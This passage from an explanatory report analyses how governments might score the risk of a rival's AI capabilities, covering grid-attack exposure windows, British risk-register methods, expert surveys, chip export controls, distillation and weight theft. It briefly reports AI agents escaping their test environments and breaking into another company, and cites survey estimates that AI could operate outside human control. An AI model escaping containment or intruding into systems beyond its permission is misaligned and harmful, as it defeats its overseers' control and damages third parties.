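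The standard deviations are also guesses, and people are often too sure of their dates. The CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was almost four years too late. If the standard deviation of the rival's date is six months, the chance of a gap falls to 76%, but the expected exposure rises to 6.0 months.

Most defences also spread gradually, so a single date for D is misleading. If half of the grid's substations are safe by month 9 and the rest by month 15, the average of month 12 is wrong for every substation. The assessor can run the calculation separately for each group and give more weight to the substations that supply hospitals.

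Finally, 5.4 months of expected exposure does not mean 5.4 months of attacks. The rival might have the capability for the whole period and never use it, or might cause most of the damage on the first day.

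## Rating likelihood and impact

A minister deciding whether to pay for faster grid upgrades needs to know how likely an attack is during the expected 5.4 months of exposure, and how much damage it would do. Governments already rate floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks by likelihood and impact. Britain publishes much of its method, and Australian researchers have tried it on AI.

### The British method

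The UK Government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version of it, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which accompanies the register, counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

For each risk, the responsible department describes a *reasonable worst case*, the worst plausible version after officials have discarded the highly unlikely ones. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. According to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this rule is meant to stop officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The guidance also requires evidence for the scenario, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent.

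Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario happens at least once in a set period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, they estimate the chance of an attack by assessing the attacker's intent, the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, and combining the three into one percentage.

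The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives each risk one score for likelihood and another for impact. It scores impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. The table shows the likelihood bands and some of the impact bands.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
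|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Both scales rise by multiples. A risk with a likelihood score of 4 is about five times as likely as one with a 3.

The seven impact scores are combined into one overall score, which the 2026 guide describes as "driven by the most severe consequences". The guide gives no formula, but the principle is sensible. An attack that blacks out the country might score 5 for essential services and 0 for the environment, and the 0 should not lower the overall score.

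Officials plot each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact instead of multiplying the two scores, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance appear far apart even if their expected losses are similar. They also rate their confidence in both scores and show the uncertainty as lines extending from each risk's dot.

The scores can change a lot from one edition to the next. The impact score for a failure of the water supply rose from 1, the lowest on the grid, in 2025 to 5 in 2026, because further analysis had shown much greater effects on essential services. Officials had far more experience with water systems than anyone has with advanced AI, so an impact score for AI should have wide error bars.

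AI is not plotted separately on the grid because the government treats it as a *chronic risk*, a long-term challenge like climate change. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers it alongside 25 others. Officials think scoring by likelihood and impact works less well for risks that are systemic and ongoing. But departments must show how AI makes sudden emergencies worse, so a rival's new hacking model would raise the score for cyber attacks. In 2026, cyber attacks were given a likelihood of 5–25% over two years and a moderate impact score of 3. This arrangement can account for a fixed capability, such as breaking into a power grid, but has no obvious place for a rival that pulls ahead in every capability.

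### Words for probability

Intelligence analysts often describe likelihood to ministers with a word instead of a percentage. British analysts use a standard list of terms called the PHIA yardstick, named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for it. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203. The risk register uses the British ranges below.

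| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Remote, or almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 5–25% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic probability | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
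| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood terms can also mislead an ally, because countries define them differently. British analysts would call a 42% chance that a rival has a capability a "realistic probability", while American analysts would call it "unlikely". The terms are also too coarse for rare disasters. Three of the register's five likelihood bands fall within "remote chance", so a minister who hears only that term cannot tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 4%. For a catastrophe, that difference could decide whether a defence is worth paying for.

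Analysts in both countries also state their *confidence*, usually as high, moderate or low, to describe the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. High confidence generally means good information from several sources, and low confidence means thin, doubtful or contradictory information. We can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst might also give a 50% chance that a secret laboratory exists, but with low confidence, because one good photograph could change the estimate to 5% or 95%. The American directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

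An assessment of a rival's AI needs several confidence ratings, because a single rating would hide which parts are weak. For example, analysts could have high confidence that a Chinese model can break into a certain kind of network, because British testers have watched it do so, but low confidence in any estimate of whether Beijing would order an attack.

### From exposure to the chance of an attack

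In the power grid example, the exposure window already covers capability and vulnerability, so only intent remains to be estimated. Suppose there is a 5% chance per year that the rival attacks the grid while it is exposed. An assessor could reach this figure by judging that there is a 10% chance of a serious crisis between the two countries in any year, and a 50% chance that the rival would attack the grid in such a crisis.

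If the danger is constant over the year, the chance of an attack during 5.4 months of exposure is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^(5.4/12) = 2.3%

The table shows the answer for different yearly chances, both on the current schedule and with the defences ready four months sooner. Having them ready sooner cuts the expected exposure to 2.5 months.

| Yearly chance of attack while exposed | 5.4 months' exposure | 2.5 months' exposure |
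|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 4.5% |

Raising the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 20% makes an attack during 5.4 months of exposure about 21 times as likely, and raises its likelihood score on the British scale from 2 to 4. Finishing the defences four months sooner roughly halves the risk in every row. The result therefore depends much more on a guess about what foreign leaders would do than on the two dates.

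Because the early defences halve the risk whatever the rival intends, the assessor can compare two ways of protecting the grid without first deciding what the rival intends. Intent matters more when the choice is between spending money on the grid and spending it on something else, such as flood barriers.

The 5.4 months already allow for the chance that the defences come first, so the assessor should not also multiply by the 84% chance of a gap. The assessor should not take the yearly figure straight from a national risk register either, because officials have already reduced that figure to allow for the chance that the attacker is incapable or the target well defended. Finally, 2.3% is the chance of an attack, but the British method uses the chance of the reasonable worst case. If only one attack in four would black out the whole country, the figure falls to about 0.6%, and the likelihood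 score falls from 3 to 2.

Using the average exposure is a small simplification, since allowing for the full spread of possible exposures only lowers the 9.6% to 9.3% and barely changes the smaller figures. The assumption of constant danger is more doubtful. A rival that sees the grid's defences improving might attack while it still can, and a crisis could raise the yearly chance tenfold within a week.

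### The Australian study

In 2025 an Australian policy group, Good Ancestors, published a study that applied the British method to AI. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) summarises the results. Sixty-four experts in AI and governance assessed five threats: unreliable AI agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of open-weight models, wider access to dangerous capabilities, and loss of control by an AI company. For each threat, they estimated the chance of at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and then how severe the harm would be. The threshold for "moderate" harm was more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs.

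The experts gave top priority to the threat of access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon or carrying out an advanced cyber attack. They put its likelihood at 40–50% and expected it to cause 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2–20 billion in damage a year. They gave loss of control a 10–20% chance. Depending on the threat, 78% to 93% of the experts called the government's existing measures inadequate.

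The researchers concluded that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequences, but the two likelihoods cover different levels of harm. The British figure for a pandemic, 5–25% over five years, is the chance of a worst case in which up to half the population falls ill. The Australian figure for loss of control, 10–20%, is the chance of any harm above a low threshold. Some of that chance may come from accidents that kill a dozen people, and ten deaths would score only 2 on the British impact scale.

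The likelihood score also depends on the time period. British officials would rate deliberate misuse over two years, not five. At a constant rate, a 40–50% chance over five years is about 18–24% over two, which lowers the score from 5 to 4.

None of the five threats is a rival state. The study gives some idea of what might happen if a capability spreads to many people, but its estimate for dangerous capabilities is little help in judging whether Beijing or Washington would use one. Good Ancestors' *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* used the results to argue that some AI risks need new measures, just as Australian politicians were debating AI regulation. The group's possible interest in the results doesn't make the ratings wrong, but people who think AI is dangerous may have been more willing to spend time on them.

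### The AI Risk Barometer

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results of the AI Risk Barometer, a survey project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The survey's respondents come closer to the people who would assess a rival. The researchers sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, diplomats and former White House staff.

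Respondents were asked for the three greatest threats from AI to American security, and 72% included misuse by adversaries, the most common choice. AI-made disinformation was second at 51%. A majority, 54%, thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% thought it would reduce the risk. These answers show what worries officials, but they do not provide the missing number for intent. A respondent can choose a threat because it would be terrible, even if it is unlikely. "Adversaries" could also mean terrorists as easily as states.

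Respondents disagreed widely about the probability of losing control of AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but a quarter said 15% or less, a quarter said 75% or more, and answers clustered towards the two ends. Some of this disagreement may come from the question's wording, since one respondent might count a single agent that briefly escapes a test, while another might count only a permanent loss of control over powerful systems. Respondents also split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level abilities in every field, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

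Twenty-six percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. Most gave lower figures, commonly between 1% and 5%. Respondents also disagreed about how much risk society should accept in return for leading in AI. About a third put the limit below 1%, while 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

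The headline result was that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the most they would accept. That is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 people, less than a third of everyone surveyed. It includes the 16% whose estimate and limit fell in the same range, some of whom may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit. The clearer result is that 45% of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than the one they would accept.

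Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited through professional networks and may have attracted people who already worry about AI. All the respondents were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, supported the project. A similar survey of Chinese officials would be very useful, since an assessor in Washington needs to know what the Chinese government fears and intends, but the Ministry of State Security seems unlikely to take part.

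### Decisive advantage or slow diffusion

The impact score depends most on how much a lead in AI is worth, which is disputed. Some people expect that the first country with AI far more capable than humans will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Others expect the benefits to arrive gradually and rivals to match most of them.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the prediction of a decisive advantage. AI systems take over AI research, so the leader improves faster and faster and even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses these systems to invent and mass-produce weapons, such as missile defences, drone swarms and cyber attacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and can defeat every opponent with little loss to itself. Its own staff keep control of the AI throughout. Leopold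 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be enough.

The prediction requires all four steps to happen, so there is more room for doubt than a vivid description suggests. If each step has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%, which scores 4 for likelihood on the British scale. If each has a 20% chance, the chance of all four is under 0.2%, which scores 1.

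People who expect AI to spread more slowly dispute several steps in the argument. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a case in which AI's abilities improve gently as developers add resources, and links this view to treating AI as a "normal technology". Armed forces are also slow to absorb AI, and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that its military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process". Many respondents to the Barometer agreed, and blamed incompatible data systems and slow procurement. While the leader's forces adapt, rivals can copy the technology or develop their own.

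If research by AI were already producing a runaway lead, we would expect rivals to fall further behind, but the public measurements from 2026 do not show this clearly. The hacking lag held roughly steady in the second half of the year, although each month of lag came to mean a larger gap in ability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford University figures in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 points in 2023 to about three. However, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 warning that capabilities might accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Their warning is not a measurement, but it is worth taking seriously because they can see unreleased models.

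The evidence for sudden jumps in particular skills is stronger, and includes the performance of OpenAI's Astra models on the Zero Energy network. Pruet and colleagues call such uneven progress "spiky AI" and place it between the gentle and abrupt cases. They also say that discovering new ways to break encryption could upset the balance between states. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are examples of such discoveries, but knowledge that two companies can find separately is hard to monopolise. Such knowledge can still stay secret for some time. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography and kept it to itself for years before outsiders published the idea.

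The step from better research to victory without harm to the winner has the least evidence behind it. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. By 2040 that would produce as much progress as a century at the old rate, and the last of America's twelve planned missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find, so this could undermine deterrence. But the country leading in AI would have to build the sensors, spread them across the oceans and trust them to find nearly every submarine, because a few survivors could still destroy its cities. People who expect AI to give a decisive advantage reply that robot factories could make the equipment very quickly. But those factories would be easier to see than a computer program, and a rival would have some time to respond,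 perhaps with a preventive attack.

The two views lead to different scores. If rivals can match most advances, the assessor should rate each harm on its own. A typical cyber attack on infrastructure might get an impact score of 3, and a national blackout a 5. A rival's decisive strategic advantage would also get a 5, the maximum, although losing the country's independence would be far worse than losing its electricity for a week.

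It is also unclear whether a decisive advantage counts as a reasonable worst case. No dataset covers it, and the historical precedents are only loosely comparable. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, compare it with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, but disease and local allies contributed much to that conquest. Yet serious people inside the leading companies consider a decisive advantage plausible, and officials who wait for a precedent before acting will be too late to prepare.

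The register's rules allow several scenarios for one risk when the impacts or the necessary plans are very different. An assessor can therefore score a grid attack and a decisive advantage separately, each with its own likelihood. The two also need different plans, since new control software protects a grid but would do little against an opponent with overwhelming military power. The evidence available in 2026 supports a more precise score for the grid attack. For the decisive advantage, a range such as 0.2–6% over the planning period, with low confidence, would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure.

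### One cell, one average

A careful score can still leave out most of what the assessor knows. The top impact band starts at 1,001 deaths and has no upper limit, so an attack that kills 2,000 people gets the same score as one that kills two million. The register also gives cyber attacks on infrastructure a single position, which is the average of several scenarios that officials group together to protect sensitive information, so a gas network operator cannot tell from it whether gas is safer or more exposed than the other infrastructure in the group.

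MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried a better approach. It asked 272 experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks. This gave a spread of possibilities for each risk instead of a single cell. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that for 18 of the 24, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. But the top level was also broad, since it covered either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina would qualify because it did more than $100 billion of damage, though it killed fewer than 2,000 people.

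The researchers also reduced each spread to an average, which brings back some of the original problem. An example in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* has a 5% chance of catastrophe but an average severity of 2.55 out of 5, which sounds mild. Averages are especially misleading on a scale that rises by multiples. Suppose an attack has a 95% chance of killing five people and a 5% chance of killing 100,000. Those outcomes score 1 and 5 on the British scale, so the average score is 1.2, close to the bottom, even though the expected number of deaths is about 5,000.

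Averaging opinions causes a different problem. Suppose half of a government's advisers think the yearly chance of an attack on the exposed grid is 1%, and the other half think it is 20%. Their average is 10.5%, which gives a 4.9% chance of an attack during the exposure and a likelihood score of 3. The first group alone would give a 2, and the second a 4. The average is reasonable for calculating an expected loss, but a minister who sees only the 3 will not know that the advisers disagree, or that it might be worth paying for intelligence to find out which group is right. The Barometer's median of 33% for loss of control has the same weakness. An assessor should show both ends of the range and ask whether the decision would change between them.

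The most common shortcut is to ignore intent and assume that a rival will use every capability it has. In the grid example, this means treating an attack during the exposure as certain, when the estimates for intent put its probability between 0.5% and 9.6%. Britain leaves alone many foreign networks that it could break into, and its officials would object if another government assumed it would attack them all. The rival also has reasons for restraint, such as fear of retaliation or wanting to save a secret method for a more important target.

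Assuming that a rival's restraint will last is just as risky. Leaders can change their minds in a day, while a grid operator may need a year to replace its control software. A low estimate of a rival's intent is therefore a weaker reason to delay a defence that takes a year to build than to delay one that takes a week to switch on.

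## Slowing the rival: chips, copying and theft

In the power grid example, delaying the rival by two months reduced expected exposure by 1.6 months, whatever the rival intended. American officials and AI companies try to delay rivals by restricting their access to chips, stopping them from training on answers from the companies' models, and protecting model weights from theft.

### Why computing power matters

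Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. Suppose a large model needs 10^26 of them. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power, can do about 10^15 a second, and a data centre might achieve 40% of that in practice. A site with the power of 81,000 H100s would need

10^26 / (81,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 3.1 million seconds

or about 36 days. A site 14 times as large would need less than three days. Those are the estimated sizes of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

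So a Chinese company with sole use of a site like Horinger could train such a model in little more than a month. The chip shortage is a bigger constraint before the final training run, when researchers test many ideas and discard most of them. It also limits how many copies of a finished model can run at once, including copies that help with research.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks the laboratory's advantage might make its research only 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't run every experiment at the same time. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If controls halved a rival's computing power, four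 months of work would take about 5.7 months. This model is rough, but it shows why a large gap in chips may produce only a modest gap in time.

Export controls explain only part of the gap in chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese laboratories are also short of money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

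### The November 2026 rule

For years, American controls covered shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

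Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure of chip speed adjusted for arithmetic precision. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far too few for frontier training. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

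Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which will worry a company planning to buy more American chips more than one that already has all it needs. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the government's claims about earlier arrangements legally contestable.

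The best evidence of the likely delay comes from unnamed people familiar with two Chinese companies' plans, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot, one of the two, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. By the square-root rule, work takes twice as long after a company loses about three-quarters of its computing power, so the forecast is plausible if Moonshot rents most of its chips abroad. But the forecast describes the worst case, and Moonshot has an interest in persuading officials and data centre owners that the US restrictions are too harsh.

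Doubling the time between releases doesn't necessarily double the lag. If each new Moonshot model still comes out as close to the frontier as before, the average lag rises by three months, because its newest model is on average three months older. But if each release makes only as much progress as before, Moonshot falls another six months behind every year.

None of this will happen immediately. Moonshot can keep using the chips it already has, and a finished model needs no more chips for training. The rule should therefore barely change the estimate of a 50% chance that a Chinese developer will be able to break into the Zero Energy network by the end of March 2027. It could matter more for the forecast's later dates, although the forecast already allowed for tighter controls.

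Enforcement is a serious weakness. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, along with six other entities in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation and put off the blacklisting for months, although Bessent and others wanted it to act. American policy has also been inconsistent. The government has granted licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China while restricting the rental of similar chips elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between loose and strict controls.

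### China's own chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output gives some idea of what the country could do without American ones. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite photographs, a method similar to the one American analysts used during the missile gap. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. In some images, the fans left coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning.

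They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, which is 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if their figure for that site is right. They found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

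The gap in chip production is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and that its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Together these give Huawei roughly a twenty-fifth of the computing power that Nvidia produces. Yet according to published estimates, the United States has only about six to nine times as much total computing power as China. Other chipmakers account for some of the difference, but it also suggests that Chinese companies still depend heavily on American chips that they have bought, rented or smuggled. The November rule could be effective because of that dependence.

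National chip totals can also mislead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China needs only enough chips in one laboratory to match the leading American training runs. Its example was a site in Memphis with about 100,000 chips. Horinger has now come close to that number, but Colossus 2 has the computing power of more than a million H100s. A laboratory has to keep up with that growth to compete at the frontier, but not to repeat what American models could do in the days of the Memphis site.

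Chinese developers are also learning to use the domestic chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' questions is easier to move to new hardware than training, because it needs far fewer chips working closely together. But moving it still helps with training, because it frees Nvidia chips for research.

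### Do controls speed up the substitutes?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, was among those who argued that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance sooner. Chinese companies that can't buy American chips have to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money and customers who find faults in its chips. The United States also loses the influence it gets from China's dependence on American chips. Nvidia would have gained from looser rules, but the mechanism is plausible, and DeepSeek's work on Huawei's chips is an example.

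Looser export controls might not stop China investing in its own chips, because Beijing wants to do without American ones anyway. The controls also hold back Huawei, whose main difficulty is manufacturing. Its supplier, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's supplier can, because American controls keep the most advanced *lithography* machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Somala and Bye don't expect China to make such machines until after 2030. Huawei is making its chips larger and connecting thousands of them, but Somala and Bye still think it will probably stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

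We can test the argument against Rhodium Group's forecasts, which give the ratio of computing power in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms, under loose or strict controls and weak or strong growth in Chinese chip production.

| Controls | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with rental through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
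| Strictly enforced | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

On these figures, strict controls don't backfire by 2030, even if the critics are completely right that they cause strong Chinese production and that loose ones would have kept it weak. The gap in 2030 would be fivefold either way, and strict controls would give the United States a larger lead until then. They might backfire later, because further controls would hurt China much less once it had its own strong chip industry.

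The figures also give a rough idea of the delay in 2027. If the American total is the same in both cases, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with seven-twelfths of the computing power they would otherwise have. By the square-root rule, research that would have taken four months would take about 5.2 months. The extra five weeks could help someone patching a power grid, but would hardly help a health service that needs four years to replace its encryption.

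### Copying a model through its answers

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and this training raises the probability of the text in those answers. For example, the weaker model might give the right next step in a proof a 10% chance before training and 60% afterwards.

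Distillation saves work because finding a good answer is usually harder than copying one. A model learning by trial and error might fail a thousand times before it solves a difficult problem, while a copier needs only the one solution. Distillation can therefore make up for some of the missing chips. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

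In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale. In November Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* described an investigation of more than 300 documents that found the practice had reached industrial scale. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models. But developers who publish a model's weights expect others to build on them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to prevent unauthorised distillation.

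Their safeguards seem to have had some effect. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, and one of The Business Times' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The company hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The total delay would then be about one to four months, or more, and it is unknown how much of it is due to the safeguards. In the meantime Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says can match much larger ones.

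The crackdown also sent developers to other companies' models. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports a rush to copy Google's latest models, and Constantin (2026) says in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot has started using Meta's as well. One company's safeguards therefore delay rivals only by as long as its model is ahead of the best one they can still copy. If Google's model were two months behind Anthropic's at the relevant skill, closing off Anthropic's would delay a copier by about two months.

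It is difficult to tell how much of the overall lag depends on distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled answers. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively fixable. Published estimates of the lag combine the two, so they can't show how fast Chinese models would improve without American ones to copy.

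Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and the crackdown on distillation take hold. That would be about six months more than the lag Raschka measured in early December. But the US government had already measured eight months in May, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* put the existing lead at six to nine months in November, so a single measurement of nine months wouldn't show that the crackdown had worked. Better evidence would be a lasting increase in the lag on the same private tests, across several Chinese companies, after the safeguards came in.

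A rival that copies a model by distillation can't start until it can query the model. After each release, it still needs time to collect answers and train on them. If the leader keeps a model private for two months, the copier has to wait those two months as well, though a rival that steals the model may not have to.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are a computer file. If a model has three trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the file is three terabytes, small enough for a portable hard drive. The company that trained the model may have spent years and billions of dollars on data, staff and failed experiments. A thief who copies the file gets the result without repeating that work, so theft can erase a lead in a day.

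A country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. With a ninth as much computing power as the United States, China could run far fewer copies. That would matter a lot for a military that wanted millions of AI workers, but much less for finding a flaw in one power company's software. Stolen weights also don't improve by themselves, so the leader regains its lead with its next model if it can keep that model from being stolen too. The thief still keeps the capability it stole.

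Theft can also remove the defenders' warning. If somebody steals a model while the company is still testing it in private, the rival may have the capability before the public knows it exists. In the earlier formula, R would then come before W, and defenders would start with no buffer.

To see how theft changes a forecast, suppose a rival would normally need five months to match a new model, and there is a 3% chance each month that it steals the weights first. The chance of a theft before the five months are up is

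1 − 0.97^5 = 14%

Better security that cuts the monthly chance of theft to 1% would reduce this to about 5%. If chip controls lengthen the rival's normal development time to ten months but security does not improve, the chance of a theft rises to 26%. The rival has more time to try, and its slower progress gives it more reason to steal. A government that tightens chip controls without helping laboratories protect their weights may therefore gain less time than it expects.

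The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report that Parrack cites.

| Security level | Attackers it should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a modest effort |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

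A rival government that badly wants a particular model would count as a level 5 threat. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard was meant to stop most attackers but excluded state programmes aimed specifically at the company, which puts its goal somewhere around level 3. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, so outsiders can't tell exactly which level each laboratory meets.

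Parrack wrote in October 2026 that the leading laboratories were not on track to withstand an attack by a state and would probably need help. Parrack's source was RAND's report, which was then more than two years old, so it is little evidence about any improvements since. More recent evidence is indirect. Parrack describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Containing an AI agent is a different job from keeping out a spy, but both depend on a company controlling what happens on its own computers.

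RAND's researchers expected level 5, the highest security level, to take years and to need help from government security agencies, because it requires new research as well as money. A rival only months behind is likely to match today's models without stealing them long before any laboratory reaches level 5. Work on level 5 is still worth starting, since it would protect the models of the early 2030s, which may be far more dangerous. In the meantime, moving from level 2 to level 3 would help against criminals, who can't build a frontier model themselves.

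Guarding a model's weights doesn't protect the ideas used to train it. An employee who changes jobs can remember how a training method works, and a rival with its own chips may be able to use it. Soviet spies took similar information from the American bomb project, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors.

### Why the delay runs out

Each of these measures works less well as a capability gets older. For chips, a simple formula shows why. Suppose controls divide a rival's computing power by k, and the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of f every year. If computing power is all that holds the rival back, the controls delay it by

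delay in years = ln k / ln f

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Rival's remaining computing power | Delay if the requirement falls threefold a year | Delay if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| A quarter | 15 months | 9.3 months |

Each further halving of the rival's access to chips delays it by the same number of months, but is probably harder to achieve, because officials have to find the smugglers and rental companies they missed before. The same controls also cause less delay when AI progress is faster, which is when delay is most needed. They may not delay a capability at all if it already needs only a small part of the rival's chips.

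CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* similarly judged that an earlier American ban on Nvidia's H20 chips might gain time but could not replace a wider strategy. As Toner argued, the controls are better suited to keeping a rival away from the frontier. Even then, the rival keeps advancing and may eventually make better chips of its own.

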